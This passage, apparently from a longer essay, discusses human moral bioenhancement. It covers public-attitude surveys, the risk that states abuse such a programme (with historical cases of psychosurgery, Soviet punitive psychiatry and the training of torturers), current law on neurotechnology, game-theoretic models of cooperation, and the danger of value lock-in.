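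### What do members of the public think?

In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) tested how far people's views of moral enhancement depend on the method. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each 50 cents. Of the 384 who finished, 91 failed a comprehension check, which left 293.

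Each participant read about a 13-year-old who was bullying another pupil and could take part in a four-week programme to increase his empathy. For some the programme was a daily pill based on oxytocin, and for others it was a daily video game. The researchers described the two as equally safe and effective. Participants imagined either that the bully was their own child or that he was bullying their child. They then rated several proposals from 0 to 100.

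| Proposal | How many points higher the game scored than the pill |
|---|---|
| The bully takes part | 42 |
| The bully has to take part | 45 |
| Children whom a test identifies as likely future bullies have to take part | 27 |
| All children have to take part | 43 |
| The general population has to take part | 31 |
| The participant takes part | 39 |

The method mattered a great deal. Compulsion did not noticeably widen the gap between the pill and the game, since the difference between 42 and 45 is well within the margin of error. Specker and colleagues did not directly test whether support fell when the programme became compulsory, so the experiment can't show how much people disliked compulsion itself.

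Participants' comments suggest that many didn't believe what they had read about the pill. Participants often cited safety as a reason to support the game, while those who read about the pill were more likely to worry about safety. Others thought drugs were the wrong answer to bad behaviour, or that the pill would leave the causes of the bullying untouched. The gap therefore reflects distrust of pills as well as moral objections. It might narrow if people had seen a safe treatment work for years.

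Participants were about 13 points more willing to require the pill when the bully was someone else's child than when he was their own. The true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 23 points, and it did not appear for the game. Still, it is a reason for caution about any policy that voters approve for other people's families. Specker and colleagues had earlier found that the public generally supported using safe drugs to change criminal behaviour, which suggests that people accept more for offenders than for a school bully.

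Marina Budić, Marko Galjak and Vojin Rakić ran a similar study in Serbia, *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*. Their 337 participants also preferred other methods to drugs by a wide margin. In this study the same people rated both kinds of method, which may have drawn their attention to the contrast. The participants were volunteers who filled in a long online questionnaire, and they were not typical of the country. Seventy per cent were women, 87 per cent lived in towns or cities and more than a third had advanced degrees.

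Survey respondents were only mildly opposed to moral bioenhancement. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the median score was 3.9 among people without a degree, 3.7 among those with a bachelor's degree and 3.5 among those with an advanced degree. People who agreed that the end justifies the means were somewhat more favourable. Those who had already heard of moral bioenhancement were no more or less supportive overall than those who had not.

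Budić and colleagues used factor analysis to see which answers went together, and found that answers about compulsory programmes to improve security grouped separately from answers about letting people choose a pill for themselves. The two groups were only weakly correlated (0.12), so people who supported letting others choose were hardly more likely than anyone else to support compulsory programmes. This counts against treating "support for moral bioenhancement" as a single opinion.

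The researchers also concluded that personal freedom mattered relatively little to their participants, partly because questions about it did not form a separate group. The lack of a separate group does not show this, because factor analysis relies on differences between people's answers, and if nearly everyone had valued freedom highly, their answers would hardly have differed. The questions about free will belonged to the second-largest group, which the researchers called "fear of change", along with worries about identity and unnatural methods.

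## Who would set the target, and how the power could be abused

Before anyone can consent to moral enhancement, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. A person who takes a drug of her own accord can decide that for herself, but in a public programme, officials and scientists would decide it for everyone else.

### The problem of authority

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) recognise the difficulty Andersson raised, that the people running a programme would need enhancing themselves, and call it the "bootstrapping problem". They think the research would be cheap enough for flawed people to fund, but doubt that those people would use the results wisely, given how they have used other technologies. They offer no solution, and warn against both hoping for too much and giving up too early.

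People with serious faults can still recognise an improvement, so the problem is not hopeless. Most of the MPs who voted to free the slaves in 1833 would never have given working men the vote. Other people could argue with those MPs and eventually replace them. But a drug might change the people who judge its effects, as it changed Clara's view of her own savings. If it made citizens more trusting, they would probably also trust the government that gave it to them.

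Persson and Savulescu answer the charge that they would impose a controversial morality by saying that they mostly want to help people do what they already believe is right. They argue that hardly anyone would defend indifference to distant strangers or to large numbers of victims. But in the same chapter they write favourably of raising children in a society that discourages preferential treatment of friends and relatives more than liberal societies do. A woman who pays her brother's rent before she gives to charity might not think such a society would help her live by her own values.

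Sparrow argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that no state could run such a programme without favouring some moral views over others. Cultures may all value altruism and justice, but they disagree about how much these matter compared with other virtues. Greater concern for strangers could make it harder to meet obligations to family or fellow believers, to succeed in business, or to live contentedly in a monastery while injustice continues outside.

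Sparrow concedes that almost everyone agrees that murder, rape and torture are wrong, so a treatment that made only these less likely would be much less controversial. He also notes that some philosophers think states can never be neutral about the good life. They care instead about whether citizens chose the programme democratically. His objection applies equally to a national programme of moral education designed to reduce crime.

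### Would better people deserve more power?

Sparrow's more original objection is that moral enhancement could undermine political equality. Even if everyone received the same treatment, it would work better on some people than on others, and scientists able to improve moral dispositions could presumably also measure them. A society could then identify its morally best members, who might seem entitled to more say in running it.

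The morally enhanced might also gain power without anyone granting it. Sparrow adapts an argument Buchanan made about cognitive enhancement. People who can rely on one another need fewer contracts, inspections and lawyers, so the morally enhanced could do better by working only with each other. If enough of the economy worked this way, unenhanced people would lose much of their place in society.

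Some common defences of democracy are weak arguments against rule by the enhanced. One is that large groups tend to be right. If 1,001 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies, and they decide independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A majority of eleven enhanced rulers, each right 75 per cent of the time, would do slightly worse, at about 97 per cent. But Sparrow points out that voters are not independent, because many rely on the same few news sources. If the voters were split evenly between five newspapers, each right 55 per cent of the time, and voted as their newspaper advised, the majority would be right only about 59 per cent of the time.

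The enhanced rulers' judgements would not be independent either. Eleven people who had taken the same drug might share the same blind spots, and if they always agreed, they would be right only 75 per cent of the time. They would still do better than the newspaper readers, but only because these invented figures assume that the treatment makes people much better at judging policy. Becoming kinder does not by itself give someone the knowledge needed to judge policy, such as how a tax affects rents.

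In *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement*, one of the replies published alongside Sparrow's article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Ram-Tiktin rejects the idea that morally better people should have more rights. Most people already think that a judge is morally better than a convicted rapist, but the judge has no greater civil rights and can send him to prison only because of her office. Ram-Tiktin adds that anyone who had really improved morally would refuse political privileges, because the equal worth of human beings is one of the most basic moral convictions.

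Sparrow had anticipated this reply. In Plato's *Republic*, the philosophers rule reluctantly, out of duty, and enhanced people might do the same if they believed their rule would benefit everyone. Whether they accepted would depend on how much weight the designers of the treatment gave to equality, which raises the problem of authority again. Sparrow also observes that many places already stop convicted criminals from voting. But criminals lose the vote for something a court found they had done, which is very different from losing it over a score on a test of disposition.

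Ram-Tiktin follows the philosopher John Rawls and argues that, to choose a target, a liberal state need only find values that all reasonable people share, such as tolerance. This is close to DeGrazia's consensus and has the same difficulties. Her own worry is that if the treatment worked best on people who were already clever and well behaved, everyone else would fall further behind in competing for positions that require good moral judgement. She doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the project, and compares the treatment to a medicine that fails in people with certain genes. Doctors keep prescribing it to those it helps, and researchers have a duty to look for something that works for the rest.

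Persson and Savulescu were less conciliatory and accused Sparrow of making a "fetish" of egalitarianism, Symons reports in *Moral bioehancement debate intensifies*. Another contributor, Fabrice Jotterand, thought the project wrongly assumed an objective account of morality to promote.

Sparrow expects that moral bioenhancement will never work, but he thinks a failed programme could still be dangerous if people believed it had succeeded. Astronomers saw canals on Mars for years because they expected to, and a claim that someone has become more moral is even harder to disprove. Authoritarian rulers have long claimed that only they can be trusted to serve the nation, and they could cite a course of treatment as proof. They could easily produce supporting data by giving their ministers a questionnaire, since even the ReSource module on breathing improved how people described themselves.

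### Pacifying the discontented

A government can respond to unrest by treating the people who complain instead of addressing their complaints. In 1967, after riots in Detroit and other American cities, the Boston doctors Vernon Mark, William Sweet and Frank Ervin wrote a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They accepted that poverty played a part, but asked why most people in the slums had not rioted. They suggested that some of the rioters might have diseased brains, and that researchers should look for ways to identify and treat people who were easily provoked to violence.

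Mark and his colleagues operated on a small number of patients with violent outbursts, not on rioters. Many of the patients also had epilepsy. The group implanted electrodes and destroyed small parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression. The National Institute of Mental Health gave the group half a million dollars.

José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who collaborated with them, had larger ambitions. He had invented the "stimoceiver", a small implanted device that allowed two-way communication with the brain, according to *Case Study Delgado*, published by INHN, a network of historians of psychiatric drugs. In 1963 he used a radio signal to stop a charging bull. In *Physical Control of the Mind: Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, Delgado (1969) wrote that it was already possible to fit such devices to people who could move around freely.

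Delgado hoped that understanding the brain would help to produce happier and less cruel people, largely through better education. He dismissed the idea of a dictator controlling the population by radio as impractical. Another INHN history, *A Distinguished but Controversial Career*, calls his discussion of his experiments "modest and objective" but the book's tone challenging. Many readers remembered the book's subtitle and his experiment on a bull.

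Michigan is where psychosurgery, brain surgery intended to change feelings or behaviour, came closest to becoming a tool of the state. In 1972 doctors at a public clinic in Detroit planned to compare amygdala surgery with a hormone-suppressing drug in men whom the state had confined for violence. Their first candidate, Louis Smith, had spent about 17 years in a mental hospital without standing trial. He signed a consent form, and two committees, one scientific and one concerned with his rights, approved the operation.

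Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal-aid lawyer, heard about the plan, told a newspaper and went to court. The state withdrew its support, and in 1973 the judges ruled that a man confined against his will could not validly consent to such a dangerous and experimental operation. They also ruled that Smith's detention was unlawful, and once he knew he would go free, he withdrew his consent.

In 1974 the federal agency that funded local crime control stopped paying for psychosurgery and behaviour modification. Three years later, a national commission on research ethics recommended strict review instead of a ban. Court rulings and protests only partly explain the decline of psychosurgery. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* also credits effective antipsychotic drugs, the civil rights movement and changing attitudes to psychiatry with turning doctors away from the lobotomy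 by the late 1960s. According to *From lobotomy to connectomics*, interest had a limited revival in the 1970s but had faded again by the late 1980s. Opponents would have had a much harder task if the operations had been cheap, safe and effective.

### Making loyal citizens

The leaders of the Soviet Union set out to create a selfless, hard-working "new Soviet man" devoted to the common good. In 1924 Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted a Moral Code of the Builder of Communism. The first of its twelve principles was devotion to the communist cause. Several of the others, such as honesty, mutual help and conscientious work, would appear on almost anyone's list of virtues.

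Soviet schools and youth organisations taught children to put the communist cause before their families. Their hero was Pavlik Morozov, a boy who had supposedly denounced his father to the authorities and then been murdered by relatives. Historians doubt much of the story, but generations of children learned it as an example to follow.

The state also claimed to improve adults by force. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 100,000 prisoners dug a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic, mostly with hand tools. Officials called this "reforging", because hard labour was supposed to turn criminals and class enemies into good citizens. The writer Maxim Gorky helped edit a book celebrating their transformation. The camp's own records show that about 12,000 prisoners died.

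From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists helped the authorities by diagnosing some dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included an obsession with reforming society. They confined these dissidents in hospitals, where doctors could inject them with powerful antipsychotic drugs. General Petro Grigorenko spent more than five years in prisons and psychiatric hospitals after he protested against government policy. American psychiatrists examined him in 1979 and found no mental illness.

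Foreign psychiatrists campaigned against these abuses, and in 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association because it expected to be expelled. The practice largely ended in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government released political prisoners and moved the special hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry. Few people became the new Soviet man. People learned to display the approved virtues in public, while many stole from state workplaces. But the Soviet failure is little reassurance, because evidence from Nazi Germany and China's textbooks shows that other governments have changed what a generation believes.

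### Training people to be cruel

Anyone who learns how to strengthen compassion will also learn something about how to weaken it. Under the military dictatorship that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, the military police trained ordinary conscripts to torture political prisoners on command. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros later interviewed some of these men and found no sign that they had been unusually cruel before their training.

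Instructors beat and humiliated the recruits for weeks, then told them they belonged to an elite and gave them privileges. The recruits moved towards torture in small steps. They guarded prisoners, then carried food to the cells, then watched other men beat the prisoners, and finally took part. The training stopped because the dictatorship collapsed in 1974, after its disastrous intervention in Cyprus. Courts convicted many of the torturers the following year.

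Compassion meditation also proceeds in small steps, from a sister to a stranger to a hostile colleague. The Greek instructors used the same gradual approach to make violence feel normal. Drugs could also have both peaceful and violent uses. If oxytocin does make men more loyal to their own group and better at coordinating an attack, an army might find it more useful than a peace programme would.

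Persson and Savulescu accept that all powerful technology has this problem. The Greek instructors, though, needed no advanced science. States already know how to make men obedient and brutal, but nobody knows how to make a population reliably kinder, so research into both may teach us more about making people kinder. This argument is less reassuring for a drug that works quickly and secretly, because the Greek method took months and left witnesses.

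### Would safeguards have worked?

These cases show that treating only defects that everyone recognises, one of the usual proposals for preventing abuse, gives little protection unless someone independent checks the diagnosis. Violence is such a defect, and it was the stated target in both Boston and Detroit, but agreeing that violence is bad does not settle whose violence needs treatment. The Boston letter raised the possibility of brain disease in rioters but not, for example, in police officers who beat them. Soviet psychiatrists claimed to treat schizophrenia, a real illness, in people who did not have it.

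Reversibility would have helped the patients in Boston, because surgeons cannot restore a destroyed amygdala. It would have done less for hospitalized Soviet dissidents, because although the effects of many of their drugs wore off, the hospital could give another injection. A treatment is reversible in practice only if the person taking it can stop and the treatment has not removed her wish to stop. Regular breaks from the treatment would let her decide again whether to continue.

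Independent review failed in Michigan, where the doctors who wanted to operate on Smith had set up both of the committees that approved the operation. Publicity worked much better, since Kaimowitz could object only because somebody told him, and the newspaper could print the story because the government did not control it. Open publication of plans, results and failures is therefore the most valuable of these safeguards, and covert enhancement would remove it.

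Persson and Savulescu's proposals would weaken this protection somewhat. They expect that moral enhancement could never reach every would-be mass murderer, so they also want extensive state surveillance and restrictions on publishing research that could help terrorists. The restrictions may be sensible for recipes for a deadly virus. But a government could easily claim that research on controlling aggression was also too dangerous to publish, and surveillance would help it find people who tried to challenge such research, as Kaimowitz did.

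A critic quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* argues that moral enhancement is too dangerous unless citizens are educated and respect rights, and that if they are, it is most likely unnecessary. The history of antipsychotic drugs supports the claim about danger. They helped patients in countries with a free press, but a country without one used them to punish dissidents. The claim that enhancement would be unnecessary is too strong, because even the freest countries have men who beat their children and would like to stop.

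### Testing an imagined programme

Kudlek proposes three standards for judging any project of moral bioenhancement: it should be coherent, feasible and effective; it should not conflict with fundamental moral values; and it should be compatible with equality and justice, or even promote them. A project that met these standards would answer the claim that all such projects are plainly unacceptable, though this would not prove that the project was permissible.

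Her example is Jane, who is planning a terrorist attack but agrees to a treatment that strengthens her altruism and sense of justice. If Jane then gives up her plan, the treatment has worked, nobody has died and she has stayed out of prison. If she becomes more devoted to her cause, the treatment has failed the first standard. The example is easy to judge because Jane volunteers and everyone knows what she would otherwise have done.

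In a harder case, a city offers men with two assault convictions a daily pill to reduce impulsive aggression. The men can refuse without penalty, and the effect wears off within a day. Suppose that in a good trial, 30 per cent of the men on placebo commit another assault within a year, compared with 20 per cent of those on the pill.

The programme seems to pass the first standard, but the trial should also measure what else has changed. If the men on the pill were half as likely to complain when an employer withheld their wages, the city would have made them easier to exploit as well as less violent.

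The programme does fairly well on the second standard. The men consent, they can stop, and most of them presumably already believe that they shouldn't hit people. Some philosophers would question how much credit the men deserve for their restraint, but that question probably matters little to their potential victims.

The third standard is more difficult. Suppose that 300 men in a poor district and 300 in a rich one commit enough assaults to qualify, but the police catch 40 per cent of those in the poor district and 20 per cent in the rich one. The city would offer the pill to 120 poor men and 60 rich ones, although the two groups behave identically. The poor district might benefit more from the fall in violence, but it would have twice as many medicated men, and outsiders might conclude that its people were naturally aggressive. Sparrow fears that even talking about moral bioenhancement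 encourages this kind of belief.

Even if the city fixed these problems, a new mayor could later add taking part in an illegal demonstration to the list of qualifying offences. The pill and the consent form would stay the same, but the programme would have become a way to calm the opposition. Anyone who applied Kudlek's standards again would notice the change, but the standards do not require a second review. A fourth standard should therefore cover control of the programme. The law could fix the list of offences, end the programme automatically unless the council renewed it, and appoint reviewers whom the mayor could not dismiss. These measures would not stop a government willing to ignore the law, but they would make the abuse harder to hide.

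### What the law covers

The newest laws in this area deal with technology that reads or alters the brain. Older human rights law is less specific but applies more broadly.

| Law | Main subject | Would it cover a compulsory drug? | Would it cover moral lessons at school? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | Devices and procedures that measure or alter the nervous system | Probably not | Only if the school used such a device |
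| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Brain activity, brain data and mental integrity | Possibly | Probably not |
| Privacy laws in Colorado, California and Montana (2024–2025) | Data about the nervous system | No | Only if the school's supplier collected such data |
| European Union rules on medical devices | Safety of equipment, including non-medical brain stimulators | No, other rules cover medicines | No |
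| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Freedom of belief, consent to experiments, parents' rights | Very probably | Yes |

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, but *Neurotechnology through the lens of users and as a novel field* (Ashouri, Weh and colleagues, 2026) notes that it calls on countries to write its principles into their own law. The recommendation advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology on children, so a headband designed to make pupils kinder would go against it. A pill with the same purpose probably would not, which is odd if the aim is to protect the child's freedom.

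Chile was the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and leaves the details to ordinary legislation. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on the amendment to order the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that a headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case concerned reading the brain, so the ruling did not decide whether the amendment also covers a compulsory drug that alters people's motives. A court could plausibly find that it does, because a drug is also a product of science.

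The American state laws restrict what companies may do with neural data but do not forbid anyone from changing a person's character. The European rules place brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes in the highest risk class, so a company selling a "generosity headset" would need strong evidence of safety, which it could provide without showing that generosity was the right target. Ashouri and colleagues still consider oversight of non-medical neurotechnology inadequate, partly because companies can fund and conduct their own research without outside review.

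The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments without free consent, and coercion that would impair people's freedom to hold a religion or belief of their choice. It also requires governments to respect parents' freedom to have their children educated in line with their own moral convictions. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights applied a similar European provision to a case brought by Danish parents who objected to compulsory sex education. It ruled that Denmark could keep the lessons as long as schools taught in an objective, critical and pluralistic way and did not aim to indoctrinate. A compulsory course in compassion could meet that test if pupils were free to argue with it. It is hard to see how a drug could, since taking it would not expose pupils to opposing views.

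Utah has a more direct rule, described in *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, that makes it a crime to give anyone psychiatric treatment, including a lobotomy, in order to change their belief about God. The rule applies whatever method the doctor uses, which is an advantage over laws about devices, but it protects only religious belief. Prosecuting a doctor who tried to change a patient's politics or loyalty to her family would require another law.

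A well-worded legal protection is of little use without courts that can enforce it. The Soviet Union ratified the International Covenant in 1973 and went on confining dissidents in psychiatric hospitals for more than a decade.

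## What would follow if most people changed

Even with legal limits on what a government can do to its citizens, the effects of a successful programme that everyone accepted would be uncertain. Trials compare individuals while the society around them stays the same. If most people became kinder, their society would change too, with effects that trials of individuals could not measure.

### Why kindness alone invites exploitation

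Suppose four players in the shared-pot game from the cooperation experiments each have 10 units, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 before dividing it equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each ends with 16. If one player keeps his 10, the pot of 30 becomes 48 and everyone gets 12, so he ends with 22 and the others with 12.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each player who keeps his money ends with |
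|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A player gains 6 units each round by keeping his money, whatever the others do. If enhancement made three of the four players contribute unconditionally, the fourth would still be tempted to keep his. Over ten rounds, he would earn 220 units and each of the others 120. He would have no reason to start contributing, and anyone who saw his results might reasonably copy him.

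The fourth player is no longer tempted to keep his money if the other three are conditional cooperators, who contribute only as long as everyone else does. If he keeps his money in the first round and they then stop contributing, he earns 22 in that round and 10 in each of the next nine. His total is 112, compared with 160 if he had contributed throughout. But stopping also costs the other three money, because they end with only 102 each.

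Punishment is more precise. If each of the three pays 1 unit to take 3 from the free-rider, he ends the round with 13, less than the 16 he would have had by contributing. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran experiments with the same multiplier and price for punishment. Contributions fell over time when players could not punish and rose when they could, even though players never met again, so punishing could not profit them later.

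A treatment that made people too gentle to punish could therefore do harm. If one of the three contributors cannot bear to fine the free-rider, the free-rider ends with 16 and loses nothing by cheating. If two cannot, he ends with 19 and gains by cheating. Citalopram might have this effect, since it made volunteers less likely to reject unfair offers. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Walker's reply that critics wrongly assume the virtuous are "meek or compliant". He is right about virtue, but a drug could make people meek without making them virtuous. Compassion training looks safer in this respect because it did not change people's willingness to punish in the ReSource trial.

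In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated what might happen if people could choose their own dispositions. Each of the 100 simulated people gave some weight to their own gains and some to other people's. In each of 5,000 periods, they played ten two-person games, then shifted their weights towards those of people who seemed to be doing well.

The result depended on what share of the poorest the simulation removed and replaced with typical humans. When it replaced the bottom 5 per cent, the population almost always became mildly prosocial, with people valuing both their own gains and other people's. Without this pressure, the population could settle into a state in which people enjoyed harming themselves and everyone else. With a cut-off near 1 per cent, the two types coexisted in a shifting mixture. Sandberg and Fabiano think the pressure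 in rich countries is probably below 5 per cent and may be below 1 per cent. But if people could change only how selfish or prosocial they were, the prosocial state survived even with very little pressure.

In games like the one above, the simulated population swung between mostly cooperating and mostly cheating. Some exploited people were still satisfied because they cared so little about their own gains. So even if a survey found that enhanced people were happy with their lives, others might still be taking advantage of them. The model leaves out memory, reputation and punishment, which all help real people cooperate, so it shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

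### Who would go first?

A player who contributes alone ends with 4 units while the others have 14. Someone who became much kinder before anyone else could be in a similar position. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Walter Glannon described moral bioenhancement as a set of collective action problems, in which everyone might benefit if enough people took part but each person has a reason to leave it to others. Healthy volunteers would have to accept the risks of testing a drug, although most of the benefit would go to other people. If the drug proved safe, a majority would still have to take it for the programme to work. Making it compulsory would solve the problem of refusals but restrict people's freedom.

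A person has to decide whether to have the treatment while she still has her old values. By those values she may mind ending with 4 units, even if once enhanced she would be glad that the others had more.

Countries would face the same choice. The philosopher John Shook, quoted in the same review, predicts that each country would want its neighbours to go first, and that all would wait for the "worse" ones. A government would be especially likely to wait if it expected moral enhancement to make its soldiers reluctant to fight.

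Ward, in *Too Good for this World*, worries about the people who change first. She borrows the idea of a "misfit" from disability studies, where it describes a mismatch between a person and her surroundings, such as that between a wheelchair user and a flight of stairs. People with greatly increased moral sensitivity might feel a strong duty to act but be unable to fulfil it. Ward thinks they would suffer moral injury, as many health workers did during the Covid pandemic and soldiers do after returning from war.

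A housing officer, for example, may have 12 flats to allocate and 300 homeless families on her list. She does her best and sleeps at night. After the treatment, she still has only 12 flats, but each of the 288 refusals feels like abandoning a friend.

Ward's argument is strong against a treatment that increases only empathy, but weaker against compassion training, which teaches people to face suffering without being overwhelmed. The problem would also shrink as more people changed, because a country full of people like the housing officer would probably build more flats. The first people to change would therefore bear most of the burden and see little of the benefit. Ward concludes in the full article (2023) that any safety framework for moral bioenhancement must take moral misfits into account. This might mean treating whole groups of colleagues or neighbours together, as the Turkish programme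 did with whole classes.

### Can moral improvement spread like immunity?

Persson and Savulescu originally assumed that moral bioenhancement would have to reach everyone, and their critic Sparrow also assumes that it would work as promised only if applied across a whole society. Gibson disagrees, because behaviour spreads between people much as diseases do. In one study Gibson cites, people who had been treated rudely were later rude to others who had never encountered the original offender. If enough people were immune to a bad habit, those who still had it would rarely meet anyone to pass it on to, so even untreated people would gain some protection, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity.

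Gibson does not estimate how many people would have to take part, but a simple formula from epidemiology shows that the answer depends on how easily the habit spreads. If each case spreads to *R* people when nobody is immune, it spreads to *R* × (1 − *p*) people when a share *p* of the population is immune. The habit dies out if this number is below 1, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

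If each builder who starts evading tax leads three others to do the same, *R* is 3 and the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. If 70 per cent of builders are immune, 1,000 evaders lead to 900 new ones, who lead to 810, and so on until the habit disappears. If nobody is immune, 1,000 evaders lead to 3,000 and then to 9,000.

By this calculation, the treatment would have to be both effective and widely taken. If it protected half of those who took it, treating every builder would reduce *R* only to 1.5, and tax evasion would keep spreading. In the survey that Carter cites, 13 per cent of young people were willing to enhance their empathy. Even if the treatment worked perfectly on all of them, it would stop only habits with an *R* below about 1.15. People who refuse the treatment are also likely to know each other. Cheating could continue in a firm where nobody had taken it, even if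 90 per cent of the country had, just as measles spreads in unvaccinated communities.

Gibson accepts that the threshold may be impossible to identify and could be so high that only compulsion would reach it. But good behaviour may spread too. Conditional cooperators contribute more when they see others contributing, so a few reliable contributors might raise their contributions.

Herd immunity is suited to wrongs that people commit because others do, such as tax evasion, bribery or bullying. It would do much less to stop a lone attacker, who may not need anyone's example and may attack only once. Gibson concedes that herd immunity would not directly prevent such attacks and that police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with them.

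Some attackers do depend on recruitment, however. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of members, including trained chemists. Such a movement might never start in a population where few people were open to its message. The earlier calculations about lone actors are therefore still a good reason to doubt voluntary programmes, but mainly as protection against attackers who can act without helpers.

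### When everyone makes the same mistake

People's moral faults vary. If one official is too trusting and another too suspicious, each may notice what the other misses. If everyone took the same treatment, they would all share its side effects and the blind spots it caused.

A treatment that strengthened parochial altruism would be especially dangerous if two rival countries both used it. In a simple example, two countries are the same size, and each citizen has 20 units and can give 10 to a national military fund. Each gift of 10 brings the giver's country 16 units of security and captured resources, spread over all its people, and leaves the other country 20 worse off. If all citizens are selfish, they give nothing, because each would get back only a tiny fraction of the 16, so everyone keeps 20.

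Now both governments distribute a drug that makes people care about their compatriots as much as about themselves but does not change how they feel about foreigners. Everyone gives, because 16 units for their compatriots are worth more to them than 10 for themselves. Each citizen ends with 20 − 10 + 16 − 20 = 6 units, much less than if everyone in both nations were selfish.

Each country's trials would have seemed successful, since the drug made people more willing to sacrifice for the common good. Researchers would have discovered the problem only by testing how participants treated foreigners. The mixed findings on oxytocin and group loyalty suggest that this mistake is a real possibility.

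A country might not be able to avoid the problem by making its own people kind to everyone. Sandberg and Fabiano point out that groups whose members cooperate closely tend to be the least cooperative with other groups. They also cite models by economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, in which cooperation and hostility to outsiders could only have evolved together. If those models are right, a population that was kind to everyone would lose every conflict with a more parochial neighbour. But the models describe Stone Age bands, which, unlike modern countries, could not sign treaties or inspect each other's weapons.

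Universal use would also make errors harder to detect. If a drug slowly made people less curious, researchers would normally find out by comparing users with non-users, but they couldn't do this once everyone took it. Governments could reduce this danger by introducing a treatment in different regions at different times, and by relying on several methods. Sandberg and Fabiano warn that "moral monocultures" may be as fragile as biological ones. In their simulation, uniform populations cooperated reliably but had no subgroup able to resist when cheats arrived.

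### How hard would it be to undo?

| Method | What happens if the programme stops | Who could reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling or contemplative training | Adults keep some of what they learned, but new children do not learn it | The next generation's parents and teachers |
| A daily drug | The direct effect wears off | The people taking it, if they still want to stop |
| Embryo selection | Those already born keep their genes and pass some of them on | The next generation's parents, by choosing differently |
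| Heritable gene editing | The edited genes can pass from generation to generation | Later parents, by editing embryos again |

Schools have to start again with every child. This makes progress easy to lose, but it also gives each generation a chance to correct the last one's mistakes. Germany stopped teaching Nazi ideas in 1945, although many people who had already learned them kept them for life.

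Drugs are easier to stop, perhaps too easy, because their supply can fail. After a hurricane damaged factories in Puerto Rico in 2017, hospitals across the United States ran short of even bags of saline. If a country relied on a drug for moral enhancement and had cut its police force as a result, a similar shortage could leave it in serious trouble.

Heritable editing is the most permanent method, but it would not spread through a population by itself. If parents edited both copies of a gene in 1 per cent of babies, and those babies later had as many children as everyone else, only about 1 per cent of copies would be the edited version a century later. Most parents would have to take part to change a whole population. Selection is easier to counter than editing, because it leaves the other variants in the population for later parents to choose.

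People who had grown up with edited or selected genes could not undo them, but their society could usually change direction within a few generations. The greater danger is that its members would no longer want to change direction.

### Value lock-in and the loss of dissenters

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. Ordinary moral teaching rarely causes this because it always fails to persuade some people, and a few of them turn out to be right.

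In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker from Pennsylvania, protested against slavery at a large meeting of Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. He drove a sword into a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice, spattering the people around him with fake blood. They threw him out, and the Quakers disowned him. If a drug for making people more agreeable had existed, his neighbours would probably have thought he needed it, but in 1776 Philadelphia's Quakers banned their members from owning slaves.

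Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, argues that large programmes threaten moral progress if they aim at particular beliefs, motives or actions. He calls this direct enhancement and prefers indirect enhancement, which improves how people reason without deciding what they should conclude. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that a society is justified in acting on fallible opinions only if people remain free to challenge them, and that large-scale direct enhancement would leave fewer people inclined to do so. He applies this argument to moral instruction in state schools as well as to drugs.

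Like Sparrow, Schaefer thinks choosing an uncontroversial target such as altruism would not solve the problem, because people disagree about how much weight it should have. Persson and Savulescu could answer that a morally stagnant society is better than none. Schaefer replies with Mill's example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he believed society would fall apart without a common religion. Schaefer adds that a society unable to correct its mistakes might not survive the next catastrophe.

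Schaefer goes too far in equating any reduction in opposing motives with suppressing dissent. A man who stops hitting his wife can still argue that the law on assault is too strict. Schaefer's objection is much stronger against treatments that make people more trusting, agreeable or loyal, because those traits affect whether people object to anything at all.

A small change in such traits could matter a great deal. Suppose 200 officials know about an abuse, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a newspaper. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If a drug made officials more trusting and cut each one's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance that the public found out would fall to 18 per cent. The average official would behave almost as before, so an ordinary trial would probably miss the effect. A treatment that made people braver or more concerned for victims would make exposure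 more likely, and might produce more people like Lay.

Refusing all enhancement would not leave people's values entirely open either. If Persson and Savulescu are right about human evolution, natural selection has already built some biases into people that nobody chose, such as weak concern for distant strangers.

### Would better motives prevent a catastrophe?

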